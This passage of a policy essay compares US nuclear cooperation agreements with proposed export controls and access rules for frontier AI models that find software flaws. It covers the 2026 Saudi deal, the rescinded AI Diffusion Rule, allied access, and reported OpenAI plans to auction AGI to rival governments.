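In 2009, the United Arab Emirates accepted the strictest terms of any customer. It gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which can make both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. It also accepted the Additional Protocol, under which IAEA inspectors can look for hidden activity as well as check declared material. Members of Congress came to call these terms the gold standard. In return, the Emirates got reactors and the right to ask to reopen its terms if Washington gave another state in the region better ones.

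Saudi Arabia has now obtained better terms. The agreement that the U.S. and Saudi energy ministers signed in July 2026 leaves out the Additional Protocol and could allow uranium enrichment. The two governments will first study enrichment together for two years. If they then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host a plant that enriches uranium to 5%, and to 20% after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

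Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and operate in Saudi Arabia while keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The association objects that knowledge would leak through the joint study and the paperwork, and that the kingdom could seize the plant after a quarrel. The same objections apply to a data centre in a foreign capital where an American company runs a model and denies its hosts access to the weights.

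Supporters answer that the agreement contains everything the Atomic Energy Act requires, which appears to be true. The Act never required the Additional Protocol or a renunciation of enrichment. A defence law for 2020 only required the president to explain to Congress why he had left the protocol out, and the administration sent its explanation in November 2025. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection provisions satisfactory. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, says the deal keeps Saudi Arabia from building its programme with China and Russia, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Rubio has dropped his earlier position, since as a senator he co-wrote a bill that would have required both the protocol and the renunciation of enrichment.

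Some of the terms are also secret, because the administration classified two side letters and refused a request from senators of both parties to release them. Trump had already caused confusion about the terms on 23 July, the day after he announced the deal, by writing on social media that it depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. The Emirates or any other customer would struggle to tell from the published text what Saudi Arabia has agreed to.

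Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey, introduced a resolution against it on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). In early December the Senate was about to vote, and congressional aides expected a close result. The agreement will take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote to stop it, and aides from both parties doubted that Congress could override a veto.

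Congress could still interfere afterwards. The Democrats won both houses in November, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the new Congress will be able to make implementation difficult. Congress did this after Ronald Reagan signed a 123 agreement with China in 1985, by barring export licences until the president certified that China had met certain non-proliferation conditions. No president did so until 1998. The review also forces officials to put inconvenient facts in writing. In its own assessment, the administration admits that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on exports and dual-use goods. Such controls would matter as much for an AI model as for a centrifuge.

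### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, shortly before Joe Biden left office, BIS published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for AI. Companies could sell advanced chips almost freely to 18 close allies. BIS would generally refuse sales to countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia. Every other country had a national ceiling for the period to 2027, equal to about 50,000 of the best processors then on sale. A government in this middle tier could double its ceiling by signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security, the rule's nearest equivalent to a 123 agreement.

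The rule also included the first American export control written for model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. American and allied companies could have used an exception in many countries if they met security requirements. BIS excluded open-weight models, and closed models trained with less computing than the largest open one, because a licence requirement could not restrict capabilities that anyone could already download.

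In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody had to apply for a licence under it. BIS formally rescinded the rule, including the control on weights, in a chip rule released on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS still sorts chip exports by country. For instance, applications to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates now have a presumption of approval.

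The tiers had obvious faults. They split the European Union, with Germany in the top group and Poland in the middle one, although goods move freely between the two. The threshold for weights measured how much computing a company had used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The control also did not cover foreign customers who used a model over a network, so it would not have affected ENISA's long wait for Mythos. Even so, a Polish company could have read the rule, seen where its country stood and learned what its government might do about it. Anthropic's foreign customers had no comparable rule to consult in June 2026.

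### Powers between doing nothing and a ban

When officials found a problem in June, they had no standard procedure for testing the claim and no smaller remedy designed for AI. They tried persuasion for part of a day and then imposed a worldwide ban. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of advanced models from every developer. The agency would have emergency powers written for the purpose, proportionate remedies, and a path to mutual recognition with allies. With mutual recognition, a test by Britain's AI Security Institute could count towards an American licence.

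Proportionate remedies in June might have started on the Friday with an order from the agency that Anthropic limit cybersecurity work to customers whose identity the company had checked. Over the weekend, government testers could have tried Amazon's method on Fable 5 and on rival models. If the method extracted more from Fable 5 than from its rivals, the agency would have suspended Fable 5. Otherwise, the limit would have lapsed. The government took similar steps in the opposite order, starting with the ban.

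Critics would expect the industry to capture such an agency or a president to politicise it. Rasser replies that under the present system a private company's unverified claim can already determine what the public can use. That fairly describes what happened in June, when the government acted on a report from Amazon about a competitor's product, but it does not show that a new agency would do better. The 1980 dispute over nuclear fuel for India offers some encouragement, because although the NRC could not stop Carter, its refusal forced him to overrule it publicly and then defend himself in Congress.

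Speed is a harder problem, because an official who believes that attackers are already using a dangerous model will not want to wait for tests. A law could allow an immediate suspension that expires after a week or two unless the agency publishes its reasons, which courts could later review.

### A 123 agreement for a model that finds software flaws

Suppose Kenya's computer emergency team wants hosted access to a model like Mythos 5 to check the software behind the country's mobile payments. American negotiators could start from the nine requirements in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act.

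| Nuclear requirement | Equivalent for Kenya | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards on transferred items for as long as the customer has them | Logs of all use, open to the supplier | Yes for hosted access; no for delivered weights |
| IAEA nuclear safeguards on all peaceful nuclear work | Outside inspection of every AI model the Kenyan state uses | No |
| No explosive or military use | Tests only on systems Kenya owns or has permission to test | Partly; logs show requests but not what happens to the answers |
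| Return of items after a breach | End of access, and deletion of weights and stored findings | Only the end of access |
| No onward transfer without consent | No sharing of accounts, weights or exploits | Yes for accounts; hard for exploits |
| Physical security | Vetted staff, secure rooms and hardware login keys | Yes |
| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | Consent before retraining the model or training another on its answers | Yes for retraining on the supplier's machines; hard for the rest |
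| Approved storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Approved sites for weights and working exploits | Yes for weights on a site the supplier runs; hard for exploits |
| Same terms for whatever the customer builds with sensitive technology | Same terms for any model Kenya builds with American help | Rarely, once Kenya can work alone |

The third requirement, defensive use, would cause the same trouble that the word "peaceful" caused in India. Kenya could promise defensive use in good faith, write an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and later hand it to its intelligence service. Nuclear suppliers settled their argument over "peaceful" by banning every explosive device, whatever its purpose. Negotiators cannot ban every exploit, because defenders need some of them, but they could list required and prohibited acts instead of using the word "defensive". For example, Kenya's team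 would agree not to run an exploit against any system without the owner's written permission, and to report each flaw to the software's maintainer within, say, 30 days. The reporting duty has no precedent in nuclear agreements, but it would make withholding a flaw a breach in itself, so the Americans would not have to prove what Kenya meant to do with it.

It would also require an exception to the ban on onward transfer, because if the flaw is in a German company's software, Kenya has to tell that company. A clause copied word for word from the nuclear one would stop the team from doing this, which is what it bought the model to do.

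AI has no equivalent of full-scope nuclear safeguards. The IAEA can apply those safeguards because most states have signed a treaty that obliges them to accept inspection, and because inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium. Kenya has signed no such treaty about AI. It could secretly run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, and inspectors would have no material to measure that would reveal it. Kenya would also have good reason to refuse foreigners access to its intelligence service's computers, as the United States would.

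The right of return fails for a simpler reason, which is that an exploit is a small file and Kenya could return it and keep a copy. A reactor is hard to return, but its location is known. If Kenya had received the weights, it could also keep a copy of the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore depends on the supplier keeping the weights. A 123 agreement for delivered weights would consist largely of promises that nobody could check, much like the ones India gave in 1956.

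Negotiators could also copy the separate approvals for agreements, know-how and shipments. Congress would review the agreement with Kenya once. American engineers who wanted to retrain the model for the Kenyan team, or teach the team to do it, would need a separate authorisation, as they would under Part 810. Each new version of the model, with its safeguards, would need its own licence. Congress would be too slow to issue these licences itself, since its review of the Saudi agreement was due to last 16 weeks, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and then 5.2 in that time. Licensing officers would have to decide within days, or Kenya would always be defending its payments with an old model while attackers used newer ones.

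Kenya would probably also want the United States to promise notice before cutting off access, except in a declared emergency. A bank or ministry that builds its defences around a hosted model is exposed if the supplier's government cuts it off, as Anthropic's customers found in June. The promise would somewhat limit Washington's freedom of action, but without it Kenya might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it could keep.

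## The case for supplying allied governments

Under country-by-country licensing, every foreign government has to apply for access. People who favor supplying allies as a matter of policy want the supplying state to offer its best models to friendly governments without waiting for them to apply, help them with the paperwork, and explain any refusal.

Supporters of supplying allied governments give two reasons, often in the same speech. The first is security. Allies run networks that other countries depend on, and someone has to find the flaws in those networks before an attacker does. The second is influence. They expect a country that runs its ministries and data centres on American technology to stay close to the United States. The two reasons favour different customers and different products, and a government can accept either without the other.

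### Shared networks

In June 2017 Russian military hackers put malicious code into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. The worm, NotPetya, spread abroad within hours and disabled computers at the American drug maker Merck and the Danish shipping line Maersk, which had to close a container terminal in New Jersey. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

A defender with a good bug-finding model might have found the weak point in the accounting firm's servers first. That help would have been most useful before attackers had such a model, whether they stole it, bought it elsewhere or waited for an open-weight equivalent. The security argument therefore favors supplying allies quickly as well as generously. The benefit also depends on whether allies install the fixes for known flaws. NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed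 three months earlier, and many of the victims had not installed the fix.

Allies would have reason to want the model itself even if the United States shared its findings. An American company could run the model on widely used software such as Windows, report the flaws, and let the patches reach everyone, but nobody outside the Netherlands has any reason to examine the control software of a Dutch flood barrier. Dutch engineers would have to send the code to the Americans or use the model themselves, and they would probably prefer to be the first to read the results.

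The security argument supports hosted access for people who defend unusual or important systems. It gives little reason to sell an ally a chatbot for routine government work, such as in its tax office, and no reason to deliver model weights.

### Staying in the supplier's orbit

William Kimmitt, the US under secretary of commerce for international trade, made the influence argument in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), saying that the United States would keep its lead in AI only if it could sell the technology to its allies. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, went further in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, saying that American-led systems should be "the global default".

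When a ministry keeps its records on one company's cloud, it trains its staff on that system and writes its contracts and security rules around it. Switching suppliers would mean a year or two of expense and disruption, so the ministry renews. The supplier's government gains a customer that follows its technical standards and is more reluctant to quarrel with it, while a Chinese competitor loses the sale.

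The model contributes least to this hold, because many customers use several models through one piece of software and can switch between them. Cloud services, chips and stored data are harder to replace, which helps explain why the US government wants to export complete packages.

A supplier also loses influence by using it. Helberg complained in the same remarks that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". An allied minister whose agencies lost access to Anthropic's models in June could say the same of Washington. In December Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, listed the United States alongside China among the countries that had restricted access to technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). She wanted Europe to invest where its dependence was most dangerous.

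### Skybolt and Polaris

The 1958 agreement gave Britain access to American warhead designs, but Britain also needed missiles to carry its warheads. In 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell it Skybolt, an air-launched missile still in development, and Britain cancelled its own missile, Blue Streak. Two years later the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests.

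Kennedy met Harold Macmillan at Nassau in December 1962 and promised him Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile. Britain would build the submarines and warheads itself and assign the force to NATO, except where "supreme national interests" were at stake. Kennedy offered France similar terms, but Charles de Gaulle publicly rejected them the next month, and France built its own missiles.

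People who want to supply allies can claim Britain as a success, because it got a better deterrent than it could have built alone for the money and has stayed close to Washington. Its Trident missiles come from a stock in Georgia that it shares with the US Navy. But Macmillan had built his defence policy around one American missile, and Britain nearly lost its deterrent when Washington cancelled it. De Gaulle concluded that France should not depend on the United States. France took its forces out of NATO's integrated command in 1966 but remained an ally, which suggests that the alliance needed less dependence than the influence argument assumes.

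### The American exports programme

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages. The department published its rules in the Federal Register (2026) the following April. Companies form a consortium and offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for a particular use such as health care or defence. American manufacturing should account for at least 51% of the hardware's value. This target can be hard to meet because Taiwanese factories make most advanced chips, but a package that falls short can still qualify. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" such as China.

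In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the chips or the model, but only in a package for its own country. The Commerce Department could in principle promote a package for France built around Mistral's models. This would please allies that want AI of their own, but it would also weaken the reliance on American technology that the programme is meant to create.

Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline (US Department of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). Lutnick, whose department runs the programme, lifted his controls on Anthropic's models the same day. On 16 November the department approved 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). American commercial diplomats will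 offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). A second route opened on 30 November for companies that want help with a single deal and don't sell all five layers.

By early December, the programme had mainly produced a list of sellers. An approved consortium can get introductions to foreign officials, a faster review of its export licences and referrals for federal loans. It is not guaranteed a licence or a sale, and it did not have to name a buyer when it applied.

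In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had also warned that the government might end up approving deals that industry would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, the business software company that leads one of the 33 groups, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Its package consists of its own cloud, data-management software, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. A foreign ministry might find this useful, but ENISA spent the summer negotiating for something else.

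Under the selection rules, a proposal also generally has a stronger case if American help could persuade a buyer not to choose technology made in a country of concern. A firm ally that would never buy Chinese equipment therefore offers a weaker case than a wavering country, even if the ally's power grid badly needs checking.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is a State Department coalition to secure the minerals, factories, energy and transport that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel were among the first to sign its founding declaration in December 2025. After a summit the following June, it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The summit produced a separate declaration on AI opportunity with 35 signatories, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica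 consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In August, the State Department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

Some of these countries have considerable bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI processors use. The Dutch and South Korean governments could each reasonably ask for access to American models in return.

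On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

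Tulsa Today printed the full text in *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree that they need to protect, among other things, goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor "a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", and infrastructure such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. They call this protection "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on AI security and resilience.

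The declaration does not promise access to any model, easier licences or notice before a cut-off. It mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in the preamble, where the signatories recognise the importance of promoting it. The declaration gave British officials no better claim to the newest version of Mythos on 16 November than they had on the 14th. The shared definitions might still be useful if the working groups turn them into matching export controls, because Washington would then have less reason to fear that a model sent to Tokyo or London would end up in other countries.

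### What allied agencies received

The largest test of the security argument was Anthropic's plan to widen Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. The new partners sensibly included private companies such as SK hynix, since companies run many of the networks an attacker would want to reach. The June directive then interrupted the expansion. Even after Washington eased the restrictions, foreign institutions' access to Mythos "remained in limbo", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

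After a long wait and a summer of argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment.

The evidence for the British case is weaker. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute while allowing similar American organisations to test it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. An unnamed person also told Bloomberg that the institute had not received the model. Nobody has confirmed a reason. In a statement to ITPro, the Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the exclusion, but said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a week earlier.

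UK officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. OpenAI's cooperation in the same month is evidence against such a shift, and so is the later report that the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release. If that report is right, Anthropic left the British testers out of one version and then let them back in. An ally that depends on a company's goodwill can't be sure it won't be left out again, but the exclusion was less significant than the September headlines suggested.

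### Where the line around "ally" runs

Four days after Singapore and the Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, a new BIS rule began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to either country, with exceptions for certain US-linked companies in Singapore and preapproved ones in the Emirates. The rule also hurts Israel, another signatory. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip designers headquartered there cannot qualify for the status that lets manufacturers ship their advanced chips freely, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

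The State and Commerce departments may both have been right, because a country can be a dependable partner in shipping and mining and still have traders who would resell chips to China. If so, being an ally is too broad a criterion for deciding who gets a dangerous model.

The membership of Pax Silica is no better guide. Kazakhstan belongs, although it has a mutual defence treaty with Russia. Bean cites critics who complain that the coalition leaves out Canada, whose power grid is connected to the American one. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the two countries, partly because a software bug had disabled the alarms in a utility's control room. If the purpose is to protect shared networks, Canada should have high priority. Kazakhstan would take priority over Canada only if the purpose were to win over countries that might otherwise buy from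 China.

Officials need one list of recipients for models that find software flaws and another for office software and ordinary chatbots. For the first list, they could start with the systems whose failure would do the most damage to other countries, then check whether the people who defend those systems can keep a login secure. They could be far less selective with the second.

### Testers and defenders

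A testing institute and a network defender need different kinds of access to the same model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests how dangerous a model is, so it needs access before release, with the safeguards off. A few people on secure machines can do this testing in weeks. A power company's security team needs the model every working day, including each new version, because attackers will upgrade too. The team can leave most safeguards on as long as they don't block it from examining the company's own systems.

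It makes more sense to give the institute's testers fuller access for a short time, and defenders a narrower service that they can rely on for years, than to give both the same access. If 200 defenders had the testers' version, an attacker would need to steal only one of 200 logins to get an unrestricted model. If the testers had the defenders' version, they would learn little about what a thief could do with the weights.

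ENISA fits neither description well. It advises and coordinates, while national agencies and companies defend most of Europe's networks. They could learn from its testing whether the model is worth having, but the security benefit will be small until some of them can use it too. Britain raises a different difficulty because its testers work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. An American official might reasonably ask whether a flaw found in a safety test will go to the software's maker or to British spies.

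### When an ally passes it on

Suppose ENISA finds a flaw in a records system that hospitals use in a dozen member states. It has to warn their national agencies, but any government it warns could exploit the flaw before the hospitals are safe. Under the 1958 agreement, Britain needs American authorization before it passes on nuclear information. That requirement works for weapon designs, which very few people need to see, but it would be far too slow for warnings about hospital software. A supply agreement could instead let ENISA tell the software's maker immediately and other governments when a fix is ready, with an exception for attacks already under way.

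Israel's announcement of the San Francisco Declaration made preventing the "unauthorized transfer or leakage" of know-how a central aim, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The declaration has no rule on consent and no penalty for a signatory that lets technology leak. For chips, BIS does not rely on allies' promises. Its November rule, which applies in Britain and Japan as well as Indonesia, requires a licence to export advanced chips to any foreign data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, the leading AI chip of 2023. The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the operator won't say, BIS presumes that the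 exporter knew where the computing power was going.

A company that hosts a model for an allied ministry could accept a similar duty. It would ask who uses each account and check its logs for access by contractors in third countries.

The penalty for breaking the rules is harder to settle. When Washington distrusted SK Telecom, it asked Anthropic to cut the company off. Cutting off an allied cyber agency would also stop the network repairs that the model was supplied for. Washington could instead let the ally keep its current model but withhold newer versions. ENISA was in roughly this position that September, though it had broken no rules.

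## The case for letting companies choose their government customers

Officials choose the recipients under both a licensing system and a policy of supplying allies. Some people in the industry would leave the choice to the companies that build the models. A developer would decide which foreign governments to serve, put its conditions in the contract and cut off any customer that broke them. The state would still enforce sanctions and criminal law, and it might test the models, but it would not review the developer's customers.

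### What developers know

A developer tests a model for weeks or months before releasing it to customers, so its engineers know which tasks the model does well and which of its safeguards fail when users try to get around them. The developer can also change the service while a customer is using it. If a ministry's requests start to look like preparation for an attack, the company can turn off exploit-writing that afternoon, ask for an explanation, and turn it back on the next day. A licensing officer who wanted the same result would have to learn from the company what had happened and then amend a licence.

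Supporters can add that a supplier needs to be able to keep its promises. After the June controls, Fortune (2026) argued that potential customers now had to recognise that relying on American models for anything essential might be unwise. Anthropic could not have reassured them, because someone else might again decide to interrupt their access.

Developers know much less about their customers than about their models. When Washington asked Anthropic to drop SK Telecom, officials may have had intelligence that the company lacked. But officials could share such warnings and still let the company choose its customers. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the president had already told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, in a memorandum issued a week before the June directive, to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced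 models, for instance by vetting staff. The same agencies could help vet foreign customers. The company would still decide how to respond to a warning, and a company that badly needed the sale might find reasons to dismiss the warning.

### The GPT-5.6 list

In late June 2026, OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models. Trump's executive order on voluntary testing let developers offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. But *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, from The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had pushed for the phased release. Lutnick then phoned Altman and warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

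*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations got the model at first, and OpenAI did not disclose who they were. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

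The complaint was fair, because the executive order had not mentioned a list of approved customers and nobody published the criteria for getting onto it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model before the wider release in July, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The evaluators needed this help, which supports the claim that developers know their models best. It also shows that officials can get that knowledge from developers when they need it. The delay was about as short as Altman had hoped.

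But his objection covered all customers, and most of OpenAI's customers are not governments. A hospital in Ohio loses something when it has to wait two weeks for a better model, and the delay adds very little security. The case for letting OpenAI decide alone is weaker when the customer is a foreign intelligence service.

### A company stricter than the law

Anthropic's terms of service already barred users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but Chinese companies kept gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations controlled by such countries, wherever they operate, including any that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A software firm with a Chinese parent company would lose access even if all its staff and computers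 were in Singapore.

Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that a foreign subsidiary would find it hard to resist such demands. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). OpenAI's products were also unavailable inside China, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), so the ownership test was the new part. An outside commentator quoted in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

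No American export rule required this. Nine months later, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* still called it novel for the department to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic gave up revenue for a security reason while the government was doing nothing, which is the best evidence that a company can be trusted with the choice.

The company's motives were mixed, though. It also said that Chinese-owned customers might use its models to train their own and then compete with American and allied firms. The rule has an obvious gap, since SK Telecom passed the ownership test even though Washington distrusted it. A company can also relax such a rule by editing its terms of service, without a vote in Congress or notice to the countries that feel safer because of the rule.

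Anthropic doesn't claim that companies should make the final decision. In the same announcement, it called for strong export controls. The compulsory outside tests Dario Amodei proposed in June would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

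### OpenAI's "countries plan"

The hardest case for supporters of company choice is an idea that OpenAI's leaders discussed in 2017, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described in a New Yorker article about Altman in April 2026. At the time of those discussions, OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory with no commercial product. It could offer governments only a share in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of work, if it ever managed to build it.

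Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had given its executives a presentation on how to avoid an international arms race. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly proposed instead that the company profit from the rivalry between powerful countries, including China and Russia, possibly by getting them to bid against each other. Hedley understood the reasoning to be that this had worked for nuclear weapons. He described the proposal as "What if we sold it to Putin?" and said the executives did not dispute that they were discussing what might be the most destructive technology ever invented, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*.

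Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the aim as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". A country that refused to pay would be taking a risk. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* makes clear that Clark now runs policy at Anthropic and so has a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But he was in a position to know what the aim was.

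Staff objected to the plan, and one junior researcher remembered sitting in a meeting about it and thinking it was insane. The New Yorker reported that executives liked the idea and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. Hedley believed that Altman always worried more about losing staff than about a war between great powers.

OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". It says people "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations, and that nobody took a plan of this kind seriously. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, which are better evidence than nine-year-old memories, but neither Landymore nor PC Gamer reports that OpenAI made an offer to any government. The two sides disagree about how far the discussion went, and the documents are not public.

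Leopold Aschenbrenner had told a similar story in a 2024 podcast interview, after OpenAI dismissed him. He said he had heard "from multiple people" of a plan to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments, according to Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. This is hearsay, and his informants may be the same people who later spoke to The New Yorker. His account shows that the story was circulating before 2026 but hardly makes it more likely to be true. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) later discussed the plan as a national security concern, along with Altman's dealings in the Gulf.

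### Why both governments would pay

The table below illustrates Clark's prisoner's dilemma with two governments, A and B. Each decides whether to fund the company in return for its technology, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are made up and leave out the company's price. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B does not fund | B funds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not fund** | 0, 0 | −3, +2 |
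| **A funds** | +2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If A expects B to stay out, A gets 2 by funding and 0 by staying out, so it funds. If A expects B to fund, A loses 1 by funding and 3 by staying out, so it still funds. B reasons the same way, so both governments fund the company and each loses 1, although each would have had 0 if both had stayed out.

The price makes this worse. Each government is better off by 2 if it funds, whatever the other does, so the company can charge each of them almost 2. Both then end up close to −3, the payoff for a government that stays out while its rival buys.

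*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out the most profitable auction for a seller whose product, once sold, harms those who didn't get it. It finds that the seller can extract money even from those who receive nothing. If the harm is large enough, the seller earns the most by taking payments and selling to nobody.

With the same numbers, the company collects almost 4 by selling to both governments. If it sells to A alone, A will pay almost 5, because if B bought instead, A would get −3 rather than +2. But the company could also tell each government that it will sell to the other unless that government pays, and promise to sell to neither if both pay. Each government will pay almost 3 to stay at 0 rather than fall to −3, so the company collects almost 6 without delivering anything, which is more than it would make by selling.

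Companies can also use fear of a rival to raise money from a single government. According to Landymore, The New Yorker reported that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

A promise between A and B to stay out would not hold on its own, because each would still gain 2 by breaking it. A binding agreement with a penalty of more than 2 for funding the company would make staying out the better choice for each government, whatever the other did. If inspectors caught secret payments only half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 4.

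Governments could also pay each other. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti's 1994 version of the paper found that the seller's scheme still works if buyers try to band together but cannot pay each other. In the example, B could offer A 2.5 to turn the company down, which is more than A would gain by buying and less than B would lose if A bought.

The company can end the game by refusing both governments, which leaves each with a payoff of 0. But if an American company sells to the US government and refuses China's, China's payoff is −3, and it has a strong reason to find another supplier or build its own model.

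All of this assumes that both governments lose when both have the technology. That may be right for weapons, but it looks wrong for a model that two friendly governments use to repair their software. Each might then gain 1 instead of losing 1, and both would be right to buy. ENISA's request was closer to the software case. A company that chose its own customers would have to judge which case it faced, and it would make money from the sale either way.

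### When the government owned the uranium

American nuclear companies had nothing comparable that they could auction. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of all fissionable material, including any that companies produced later. Companies worked for the government as contractors. DuPont had built and run the wartime plutonium plants at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

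The 1954 Act allowed companies to own reactors but not the enriched uranium inside them. When Commonwealth Edison opened its Dresden power station near Chicago in 1960, it had to lease the uranium from the Atomic Energy Commission. On 26 August 1964, Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let companies own enriched uranium and required power companies to take over ownership of their leased fuel by mid-1973. Companies still needed a licence to hold the fuel and could export it only under an agreement between governments, so the US government still controlled which foreign countries could have it.

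Supporters of company choice can answer that the government had paid for the plants that enriched the uranium, whereas private investors paid for Claude and GPT. Private funding is a good reason not to nationalise the models, but it does little to support an unrestricted right to export them, because nuclear companies did not get that right when they bought their own fuel.

### Who answers for the sale

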